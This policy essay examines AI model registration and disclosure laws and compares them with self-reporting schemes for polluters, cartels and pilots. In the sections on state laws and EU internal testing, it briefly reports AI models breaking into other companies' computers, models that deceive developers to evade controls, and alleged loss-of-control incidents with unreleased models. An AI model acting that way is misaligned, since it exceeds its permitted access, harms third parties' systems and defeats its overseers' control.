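The importance of distillation is disputed. An American official told Reuters in November 2026 that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. It is also unclear whether chip controls led to the distillation, since copying a competitor's results would save money even if chips were plentiful. Distillation through a company's own service leaves records with that company, unlike a training run in a rented data centre. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had traced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese labs.

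## Compulsory registration and disclosure for AI developers

Satellite images and building permits can show which companies could train a frontier model, but not what their models can do. Under the main proposals for an AI register, developers would supply that information.

### A register that buyers check

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed requiring developers to register any model somewhat more capable than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. Developers would describe the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office. They would not hand over the model or the data, and the office would keep the filing confidential.

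In her 2026 restatement, Hadfield would also have developers disclose the amount of training compute, the safety tests they have run and the risks they know about. They wouldn't have to run any particular test or meet any standard. She sets the threshold for registration at the limit of what the government knows, which may be well below the point where models become dangerous.

The 2023 proposal would also have made it illegal for anyone to use an unregistered model. The later version would penalize commercial buyers who failed to check that a model was registered. Employers in many countries already have a similar duty to check that new employees are allowed to work there. A buyer's software could check the register each time it sends the model a request.

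Suppose a developer makes $400 million a year in profit from business customers in one country. Filing would cost it $2 million in staff time, and it values the risk of its training methods leaking from the register at $20 million, so r, the total cost of registering, is $22 million. If only one customer in ten refuses to buy an unregistered model, staying off the register costs the developer $40 million. It therefore registers even if no official looks for it. Moving abroad doesn't help, because its customers would still have to check that the model is registered.

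Now suppose the developer keeps its newest model for its own research. The model has no buyers, so the developer loses no sales by leaving it unregistered. If the law still required registration, with a $300 million fine for failing to register, the developer would register only if it thought the chance of detection was above 7.3 percent. Customers can't report a model they have never used, so detection would depend on employees, inspectors or an accident that reached someone else's computers.

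The proposal doesn't require a lab to register models it hasn't released, because the duty falls on developers who want to deploy a model in the country. Hadfield asks whether a business that downloads a model and runs it internally should have to check the register, but that question concerns a lab's customers. The gap for unreleased models matters more now that Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly have some far more powerful than their public ones.

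A legislature could require developers to register a model when training begins. It could also have officials suspend all of a company's registered models for a year if the company hides one. In the example, the suspension would add $400 million to the penalty and lower the break-even chance of detection to 3.1 percent. But it would hurt every customer who relied on those models, so the company might doubt that officials would impose it.

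Hadfield also sees suspension as an advantage because, if one developer disclosed a dangerous ability that others had not tested for, officials could suspend registrations and quickly halt the models' use. That makes the register partly a licence, since the authority can withdraw permission on safety grounds. In the 2023 version, removal from the register punished inadequate or deceptive filings. Developers who expect officials to use the broader power will see it as a drawback of registering, as gun owners did the risk of confiscation.

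In their 2023 proposal, Hadfield and colleagues accepted the old complaint that registers mostly list harmless people, but they thought that evaders would stand out and merit closer scrutiny. This is plausible for a company that advertises an unregistered model, but one that trains a model in private stands out only if somebody already knows about it.

McKernon, Glasser, Hadfield and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a detailed design in *AI Model Registries*. Developers would register a model before public deployment and confirm or update the entry twice a year. The entry would include the number of parameters, the compute and data used, a broad description of the model's architecture and hardware, the developer's test results, and its security measures. To reduce paperwork, developers could group related models and keep full entries only for the most capable. The government would fine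 violators a percentage of their annual turnover, and business customers would have to check that a model was registered.

McKernon and colleagues warn that reporting too often or in too much detail could slow development and, in extreme cases, "deter compliance". They also acknowledge that fear of further regulation may lead developers to avoid a registry. They say their own registry is not meant as a "foot in the door" for excessive rules, but that it could later support measures including licensing, compulsory off-switches and even pauses in development.

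A law against using the register to create new restrictions would ease developers' fear of registering, but it would also defeat one of the register's main purposes, which is to help governments write better rules.

### The duties now in force

The United States briefly had a national reporting duty. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they were training a model using more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The duty applied during training, so a company could not avoid it by keeping the model private. McKernon and colleagues wrote in September 2024 that no existing model had crossed the threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The federal government has since made other arrangements, including an executive order in June 2026 and an accord that September, but the binding disclosure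 duties come from the states and other governments.

| Place | Who must file | Main filing or report | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations | Notify the Commission within two weeks | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China (algorithm register) | Public services that could sway opinion or mobilise people | File within ten working days of launch | 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) |
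| California | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York (from January 1, 2027) | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | File owners and contacts; report critical incidents within 72 hours | $1,000 a day for not filing; up to $3 million for repeated breaches of other duties |

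The EU's two-week notification period starts when a model crosses the threshold or when the developer learns that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the deadline can fall before training ends. A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can reject that argument, and it can also designate smaller models that it considers equally risky.

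Notifying the Commission requires no approval, so it is registration in the strict sense. But it brings heavier duties to test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. As with the American form that Binance never filed, meeting the duties that follow costs much more than filing. The duties to the Commission took effect in August 2025, and since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and impose fines.

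The European threshold is a tenth of the 10^26 operations set by California and New York. A developer could therefore have to notify regulators in Brussels about a model that doesn't count as a frontier model in either state. Anthropic used less than 10^26 operations for most of the Claude models it released in 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek's latest models also fell below California's threshold, although American government testers had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. From 2027, a California agency must report each year on whether to change the state's threshold.

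China has two kinds of filing. Providers filing with the algorithm register, which opened in March 2022, submit their name, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public have also had to pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion. This second filing is licensing in practice, because officials test the services and can withhold approval. The Cyberspace Administration of China had listed 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024 and 611 by November 1, 2025, along with 306 applications that mostly relied on models already on the list. The generative AI rules exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public.

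California's law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers more of what happens inside a lab. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from using their own models internally. They must also send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests. California is the exception to the pattern of ignoring models that have no customers, but it relies on each company's own assessment. The law also protects whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to tell the state that an assessment is wrong.

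Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology. AEI notes that Illinois has a similar law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, despite the federal government's opposition to state regulation.

The state laws could still miss serious incidents. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, they generally define a critical safety incident as one that causes actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, though they also cover a model that deceives its developer to evade controls. Developers might therefore not have to report a model that broke into another company's computers but hurt nobody. A federal draft from June 2026 would drop the actual-harm requirement but also leave out the deception case.

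The revenue test creates another gap. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars while planning to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence. A company like that would not have to register in New York, however much computing power it used.

No American or European rule punishes a customer for using an unregistered model. China comes closest to the buyer check, because an application built on someone else's model must display that model's name and filing number. App stores also do some of the checking. In August 2023, Apple removed dozens of generative AI apps from its Chinese store and told their developers that such apps needed official permission.

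### Does European law cover internal testing?

The break-ins by AI models in 2026 led to a serious dispute over an obscure exemption in the EU's AI Act, which does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models, and that some lawyers thought the exemption put such testing outside the Commission's authority. On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

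The companies can also point to the Act's preamble, which says the duties should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights.

But the Act also requires developers of the largest models to assess risks from "development" as well as from sale and use, and under the Commission's 2025 guidelines a model's lifecycle starts with its main pretraining run. The preamble's condition about people's rights is harder to meet once a model has broken into someone else's computers. The research exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but this may not help the Commission much, because Anthropic's models reached real systems by mistake and the Act's definition of real-world testing seems to be written for planned trials.

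The Commission's case looks strongest where a company later sold the model it was testing, because the Act clearly applied to that model at some point. The case is weaker for a model that never leaves the company. If the companies win on these internal models, they could lawfully avoid the European rules by keeping a model internal, and the Commission would have little right to ask what the model could do.

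### Three bills in Congress

The three main American bills would all go well beyond registration. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

According to Targeted News Service, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, a licensing bill, on December 3, 2026. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would carry out the checks. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas. But if approval is needed only for release, a company that expects a refusal can keep using its model privately.

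The SAFE AI Act deals with that problem directly. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced it in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Under the discussion draft, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards. Regulators could also limit how fast a company's models improved and require human oversight of its research, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

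On-site evaluators would learn far more than an official reading a form. Of all the bills, SAFE AI would also give developers the strongest reason to leave, so it would test Koonin's warning much more severely than New York's register would. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. It began in July as a bipartisan bill with uniform national standards meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original, has not formally joined the new version.

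The July version covers anyone who has started training a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to a summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). It sorts the larger developers by how much they and their affiliates spent on AI development in the previous 36 months. Spending is a better test than revenue for finding a secretive lab, because even a company with no sales must spend a lot of money to train a frontier model. The July text, published by the same office, defines catastrophic risk to include risks from developing, storing and using a model, so the definition does not depend on the model's release.

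In August the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked for federal visibility into models that companies use internally and into the automation of AI research. Either would require many more skilled officials than keeping a register of names. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing a plan that OpenAI published in June, warned that the capacity of the government's testing centre would limit how effective a requirement to test models before release could be. It thought government testing might still be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors, since there are only about five frontier labs.

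None of the bills is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Senators were separately negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

### How developers have responded

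AI companies have delayed or withheld products in Europe. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, about four months after its American and British launch, after Ireland's privacy regulator raised questions. Apple announced in 2024 that it would delay its AI features in the EU, blaming competition law, and brought them to European iPhones the next spring. Meta held back models that could interpret images, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment, though its main difficulty was privacy law and the use of Europeans' data for training.

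None of these delays shows that registration drove AI development out of sight. All of them began before August 2025, when the duty to notify the Commission took effect, and the companies blamed other laws. The products were also on public sale elsewhere, so European officials could read about them and researchers could test them. Europeans lost access, but development of the models continued in the same places as before.

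Meta's case also resembles encryption. Meta did not license the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 models to people or companies based in the EU. But it had published the files, and anyone who obtained a copy could run it. Some Europeans may have used the models without permission, and that use would be hidden even though the developer was publicly known.

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI law but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. Within days he said it had no plans to leave, and OpenAI has since opened offices in several European cities. This is only one case, but it is a reason to be cautious about treating a company's warnings while a law is being debated as evidence of what it will do.

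In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, which sets out one way to comply with the Act, and said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Most of the other large American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed in full. The code is voluntary, but Meta still had to notify the Commission and show in some other way that it was complying with the Act.

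American developers have mostly fought disclosure rules in public. xAI sued California in December 2025 over a separate law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that the law exposed trade secrets. Leading the Future, a political group with funding from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, said it would spend to defeat Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI's June 2026 plan would write the three state laws into federal law and stop states from adding their own. A company that planned to escape these duties by moving or hiding would have less reason to spend money changing them.

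In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own published framework called for. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The group could make the accusation only because OpenAI had published a framework to compare with its conduct.

The clearest evidence of people operating without registering comes from China. In the first phase of a campaign that began in April 2025, the authorities dealt with more than 3,500 AI apps, small programs and agents. Services that had not completed their filings were among the targets, but the total also included products for cloning voices and removing people's clothes from photographs, so it isn't a count of unregistered services. Local officials have also punished websites that gave Chinese users unauthorised access to ChatGPT. Operators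 like these hid a service from the regulator while advertising it to customers, and many depended on models that other companies had trained. Their behaviour is little evidence of whether a frontier developer would hide a training run.

The filing rules are not the only reason foreign models are mostly absent from China, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services there. The start-up Manus did move its headquarters from China to Singapore, but press reports at the time linked the move mainly to American limits on investment in Chinese AI and on access to chips.

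There is no public evidence that a frontier developer has moved a training run to another country, or hidden one, to avoid a duty to register or disclose. Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in Southeast Asia, but they went there for chips they could not get at home.

The nearest thing to an accusation of concealment is a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, in which ARI and other groups wrote that AI companies had not been "fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". The groups were campaigning for binding rules and did not identify the incidents in the letter. If the groups are right, the companies told the public too little about models whose existence was already known or suspected.

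The lack of evidence is a stronger reason to doubt relocation than to doubt concealment. Journalists would probably notice if a frontier lab moved abroad, but a company could train one more model in its usual data centre and leave it out of its filings without anyone noticing for a long time. The laws are also new. California's has been in force for less than a year, the Commission has been able to impose fines for four months, and New York's deadline has not yet passed.

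## Rewarding firms that report on themselves: the record outside AI

AI disclosure laws are too new for us to know whether developers will report problems that officials could not find themselves. Regulators of pollution, price-fixing and aviation have sought such reports for decades, mostly by offering lighter penalties to those who report.

Without that offer, a firm that reports its own violations can face large fines. In the 1990s the brewer Coors paid for an audit of its plant in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. Coors told the state, which would never have known otherwise, and the state then sought more than $1 million in fines. Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, use the case to show that a firm may prefer not to look for its own violations, because an audit leaves records that a regulator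 or a court can demand.

### The discount for polluters

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced civil penalties for firms that report their own violations. These penalties have two parts, one based on the seriousness of the violation and one that takes back whatever the firm saved by breaking the law. EPA waives all of the first part if a firm finds a violation through systematic checks, reports it within 21 days, corrects it (usually within 60 days) and takes steps to prevent another. If the firm found the violation by chance but meets the other conditions, EPA cuts the first part by 75 percent. EPA also won't recommend criminal prosecution of a firm that meets the conditions. Repeat violations and those that cause serious harm don't qualify.

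Nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations between 1995 and 2020, according to EPA (2021). That number doesn't show whether the discount caused the disclosures, since some facilities might have reported anyway.

Short and Toffel (2008) found in *Coerced Confessions* that a facility was more likely to disclose violations if it had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, and if the law gave it immunity for what it disclosed. But *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure. It compared 551 companies that disclosed violations between 1998 and 2000 with 551 that were caught violating the law in the same period.

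The second comparison is a poor test of whether inspections lead firms to report themselves. Companies are often caught through inspections, so the comparison group had probably been inspected more than the average company. Even if inspections pushed many firms to confess, the disclosers might not look more heavily inspected than that group. Short and Toffel's result is therefore more convincing, and it fits the prediction that people report when they expect to be caught.

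### Did the firms that confessed improve?

Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, followed 688 facilities that had disclosed violations. They matched each one with others in the same industry that had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years, then compared how the two groups changed. The sample included 19,986 facilities.

Accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as tank ruptures and spills, fell by 20 percent at the facilities that disclosed, relative to those that didn't. That was about 0.35 fewer releases a year at facilities that had averaged 1.7. Inspections of the disclosing facilities fell by 17 percent, although the EPA had never promised to inspect them less.

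The improvement came from facilities that already had clean records. Their releases and inspections each fell by 23 percent relative to those of similar facilities that had not disclosed. Among disclosing facilities with recent citations, Toffel and Short found no significant change in either. Inspectors seem to have guessed correctly which disclosing facilities they could trust.

A facility that discloses may have recently hired a better manager, who would have reduced spills with or without the policy. Matching on past inspections can't rule that out. The facilities also reported their own releases, but closer auditing should have uncovered more releases, which makes the fall in reported releases harder to dismiss. The later version, Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), found that disclosers' compliance improved too.

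Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011), in *Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-term Compliance*, found that auditing had no significant long-run effect on compliance at Michigan factories. A firm can audit itself without telling anyone, so this result doesn't directly contradict Toffel and Short's, but it suggests that looking for violations isn't enough by itself to improve long-run compliance.

In a 2010 follow-up, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel found that firms were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves if regulators watched them closely, but less likely if they had made those promises under an explicit threat of punishment. *Virtue or Else*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, also reports Short's finding that such promises improved compliance only under certain conditions. A regulator that rewards firms for reporting on themselves by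 no longer visiting them could therefore undo some of the benefit.

### Mostly paperwork

One objection to such a scheme is that it attracts firms with little to hide. Pfaff and colleagues tested this by comparing the violations that firms disclosed from 1994 to 1999 with those EPA found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5 percent of the disclosed violations but only 17 percent of those EPA found. The average fine for a disclosed violation, before any discount, was $5,674, compared with $17,800 in EPA's ordinary administrative cases and about $527,000 in cases that went to court.

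The discount itself helps explain the pattern. Let F be the full fine and x the share of it that EPA waives. A firm that reports pays (1 − x)F. A firm that stays quiet pays F with probability p, or pF on average. Reporting is cheaper only if

1 − x < p.

The share of the fine that EPA keeps has to be smaller than the chance of being caught, whatever the total size of the fine.

Suppose the chance of being caught is 10 percent. A warehouse that failed to file a form about its chemicals faces a $20,000 fine, of which $1,000 represents what it saved by not filing. Reporting would cost it $1,000 and silence would cost $2,000 on average, so it reports. A factory that put off buying a filter faces a $1 million fine, of which $400,000 represents what it saved by waiting. If the factory reports, EPA waives $600,000, but the factory still pays $400,000, compared with an average of $100,000 if it keeps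 quiet.

Under Kaplow and Shavell's rule, EPA would charge the factory no more than $100,000. But some firms would put off buying filters and confess later if they could keep most of the savings.

The eligibility rules also keep many serious violations out of the figures. Factories that discharge waste into rivers usually have to test it and report the results. EPA says violations found through these tests generally don't qualify, because the firm did not discover them voluntarily. Pfaff and colleagues' comparison therefore overstates how much firms chose to conceal.

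According to the Society of Environmental Journalists, EPA announced two initiatives in August 2008 that it hoped would bring in more reports of violations causing real harm. A policy issued that month lets a company that has just bought a factory report the previous owner's violations without paying back what that owner saved by not complying. For those violations the share EPA keeps can fall to zero, so even a small chance of being caught makes reporting worthwhile, and the buyer can also attribute the violations to the previous owner.

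Paperwork violations aren't always trivial, either. About 58 percent of the disclosed violations fell under one section of law, which requires firms to notify local authorities about hazardous substances. GTE, a telephone company, had apparently failed to tell state agencies and fire departments about sulphuric acid batteries at 229 sites, information firefighters would want before entering a building.

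That notification is close to registration in the strict sense, so the policy got many unregistered firms onto a list they should have been on. These firms had much less to fear from being listed than the gun owners who ignored amnesties did, because there was no plan to confiscate the firms' batteries.

### The first cartel member to confess

Price-fixing is a serious and deliberate offense. Cartel members secretly agree on prices instead of competing, and in the United States their executives can go to prison for it. In 1978 the Justice Department began offering leniency to firms that confessed, but officials initially had wide discretion to refuse it, and only about one firm a year applied.

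In August 1993 the US Justice Department made leniency automatic for the first cartel member to report before an investigation began, provided it met the conditions. A firm could also qualify after an investigation had started, and employees who cooperated escaped prosecution too. The firm had to leave the cartel, help prosecutors and compensate victims where possible, and it was ineligible if it had forced others to join. Applications rose to more than one a month.

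Only one firm in each cartel can get this leniency. Suppose two cement companies fix prices, and each expects to make another $30 million from it. If neither confesses, there is a 10 percent chance that prosecutors will catch them and fine each $100 million. Staying silent is then worth $20 million on average to each company. A company that confesses first gives up its future profit and pays no fine.

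Leniency goes only to the first company to confess. If both could get it, each could wait and confess after the other. As it is, a company whose partner confesses first pays $100 million, so it does better to confess as soon as it sees more than a one-in-six chance that its partner is about to. This is true even though the prosecutors' own chance of finding the cartel is still 10 percent. A polluting factory usually has no partner that might report it first.

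The auction houses Christie's and Sotheby's had fixed the commissions they charged sellers. Prosecutors were already investigating when Christie's handed over evidence in 2000. Christie's paid no criminal fine, while Sotheby's paid $45 million and its former chairman, Alfred Taubman, went to prison. But Christie's still paid $256 million to settle customers' lawsuits, as did Sotheby's. In 2004 Congress reduced the damages owed by a firm that receives leniency if it helps the customers suing the cartel.

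Leniency could in theory encourage cartels, because a firm that plans to confess has less to fear from joining one. The economist Nathan Miller tested this in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), using two decades of federal price-fixing cases. He could count only the cartels prosecutors had discovered, so he used changes in discoveries over time to infer what was happening to the hidden ones.

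In a hypothetical economy with 100 cartels, ten new ones form and prosecutors catch ten each year. A new policy then raises the yearly chance of discovery from 10 to 16 percent. Prosecutors catch 16 cartels in the first year, but that leaves fewer to catch, and discoveries drift back towards ten a year. If discoveries fall below ten and stay there, fewer cartels must be forming, unless the remaining cartels have become better at hiding.

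Cartel discoveries rose after the 1993 reform and then fell below their earlier level. Using a model, Miller estimates that leniency raised the rate of detection by 62 percent and lowered the rate of cartel formation by 59 percent. These estimates depend on the model, and he had no similar country without the reform for comparison. Prosecutors also shifted to large international cartels during the 1990s, which could have reduced the number of cases. The early rise is stronger evidence than the later fall, because cartels could also have become better at hiding.

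Either way, the policy led firms to admit to serious, deliberate crimes. Firms with much to hide will report themselves if they have enough reason to fear that someone else will report them first.

### Mistakes in the air

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

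The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead. Controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can also file them. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report, and sends the reporter a dated receipt.

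If the FAA later learns of the violation from another source, a pilot who filed a report within ten days can produce the receipt. The agency may still record a violation, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

A pilot risks almost nothing by filing, because the FAA doesn't learn from the report whom to investigate. Even a very small chance of being caught therefore makes filing worthwhile. People have filed more than two million reports.

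The reports can show that a hazard exists and how it led to a mistake. If pilots truthfully report 600 separate cases of entering the wrong runway, there were at least 600. But the reports can't show how many other pilots did the same and said nothing. If the number rises from 400 to 600 in a year, the runways may have become more confusing, or pilots may have become more willing to report. NASA doesn't check every report for accuracy, and outsiders can't contact the pilot once NASA has removed the names.

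It is also hard to say how many accidents the system has prevented. Toffel and Short cite a 2004 finding by government auditors that the FAA and NASA had no formal national programme to evaluate the system's effectiveness. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved.

This system is meant to collect reports of minor faults. The United crew's mistake hurt nobody, but a report that reached other airlines might have saved the TWA flight.

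### When people come forward

| Scheme | Who else might reveal the violation | What a reporter risks | What is excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA's audit policy | Inspectors, employees | Paying back savings; closer scrutiny | Repeat violations; serious harm |
| Cartel leniency | Any other member of the cartel | Customers' lawsuits | Later confessors; firms that coerced others |
| Aviation reporting | Controllers, other crew | Very little, because NASA removes names | Deliberate violations; crimes; accidents |

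A reward for reporting works only if silence is risky, but the risk need not come from inspectors. Cartel members fear that other members will report them, and pilots have so little to lose by reporting that a slight risk is enough. EPA relies much more on its own enforcement to make silence risky, and the latest enforcement figures suggest different trends. The Environmental Integrity Project (2026), an advocacy group, counted 16 civil lawsuits against polluters in 2025, compared with 67 in 2021 and 127 in 2013. EPA (2026) says it concluded 2,127 civil enforcement cases in fiscal 2025, the most in nine years.

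Concluded cases may have begun years earlier, so the fall in lawsuits probably better reflects what a large polluter now expects. EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results for FY 2025* reports 538 disclosures and new-owner agreements that year, covering 957 facilities. If fewer lawsuits make firms less afraid of being caught, disclosures of expensive violations should decline first.

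Confidentiality matters most where a report could lead officials to other violations. Toffel and Short used freedom of information requests to get data on firms that had reported their own violations to EPA, so those firms could not count on secrecy. A former EPA lawyer told them that the agency tended to treat a disclosure as a "red flag". One inspector said he would be more suspicious of a firm that reported itself, because a facility that makes one mistake is probably making others. Such suspicion gives firms a reason not to report themselves, even when EPA waives the fine.

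Rewards can also take forms other than lighter penalties. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sharing safety information only with AI developers that contribute their own. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends safe harbours for good-faith research and auditing.

The three schemes treat deliberate wrongdoing differently. The Justice Department forgives one guilty firm because its evidence helps convict the rest. A lone polluter has no accomplices to give evidence against, so EPA would gain much less by forgiving serious harm. EPA's policy excludes such harm, but the agency used that exclusion fewer than a dozen times between 1995 and 2020. Firms may seldom have disclosed anything that serious, and officials may also have missed some cases. EPA now processes most disclosures automatically,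 and the EPA Office of Inspector General (2022) found that the agency could not be sure it was screening them effectively for crimes and imminent hazards.

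## Incentive-based monitoring of frontier AI compared with registration

An AI developer that lets outsiders examine its unreleased models risks leaks, delays and bad publicity. A government can order developers to take those risks, or it can offer them something in return. Oversight that developers join for the benefit, rather than to avoid punishment, is incentive-based monitoring.

### What developers could get in return

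One possible benefit is a safe harbour, which reduces or removes penalties for developers that report problems or submit to checks in good faith. It is worth no more than the penalty it removes. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue has not reported an incident and thinks officials have a 5 percent chance of finding out. California's maximum fine is $1 million, so the developer would expect to lose $50,000 on average, and an offer to waive the fine would give it little reason to report. Under European law the maximum would be $600 million, or $30 million on average, and a waiver might persuade it to report. Protection from lawsuits could be worth more than either waiver.

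Brundage and colleagues also want safe harbours for auditors, and they propose that government agencies require audits in their contracts, with especially strong terms in fields such as health and defence. This would give companies that sell to the government a reason to cooperate, but it would not affect labs with no government customers.

Insurance could reach more companies. Suppose an insurer charges a developer $40 million a year for cover, or $25 million if it passes an outside audit that costs $6 million. A developer that passes saves $9 million after paying for the audit. One that expects a bad result may refuse the audit, but the insurer can guess why and charge it more. This requires insurers to cover AI risks. Some have asked governments about excluding such risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to answer quickly, whatever they decide.

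A developer that lets government testers examine a model before release may learn of a danger it had missed, especially if the testers have classified knowledge of hacking or weapons.

A developer could also report problems through a confidential channel. In the design by Kolt and colleagues, details of training runs go only to the government, while reports of accidents, near misses and dangerous abilities also go to outside experts and to other developers that contribute reports. Some information is hard to sort into these two groups, because a method for making a model safer can also make it more capable, and a developer won't want to give that to a competitor.

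### The June order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that created an American scheme of this type. The order told agencies to design classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", the organisations that get a model early, and may help the government choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for developing or releasing a model.

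*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that a May draft had allowed up to 90 days. The White House cancelled its signing after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks lobbied against the draft. Senator Bernie Sanders said the final version did almost nothing to protect Americans because it was voluntary, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called its voluntarism a "fiction".

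On paper, a developer loses very little by opting out. The law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that the order has no penalty for opting out and no power to delay a release, although the government's importance as a customer adds some pressure. *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists the likely advantages of joining as credibility with national security agencies and a say in who becomes a trusted partner.

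A say in choosing trusted partners is a weaker reward for developers than it sounds. Companies badly want to be trusted partners, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* calls membership perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", but membership mainly benefits the customers who get in. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen their early customers by themselves, so the order offered them only a share in a decision they had already been making.

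The 30 days also come before a release. A company that never plans to release a model may ask the government whether the model is covered, but it has no launch date to prompt it to grant access.

### Is the scheme still voluntary?

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic took both offline. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that on June 26 the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks, but that Fable 5, which the company had pitched as the safer of the two, was still unavailable. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, said almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the action.

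The same day, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers at the government's request. The company said this kind of process shouldn't "become the long-term default". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

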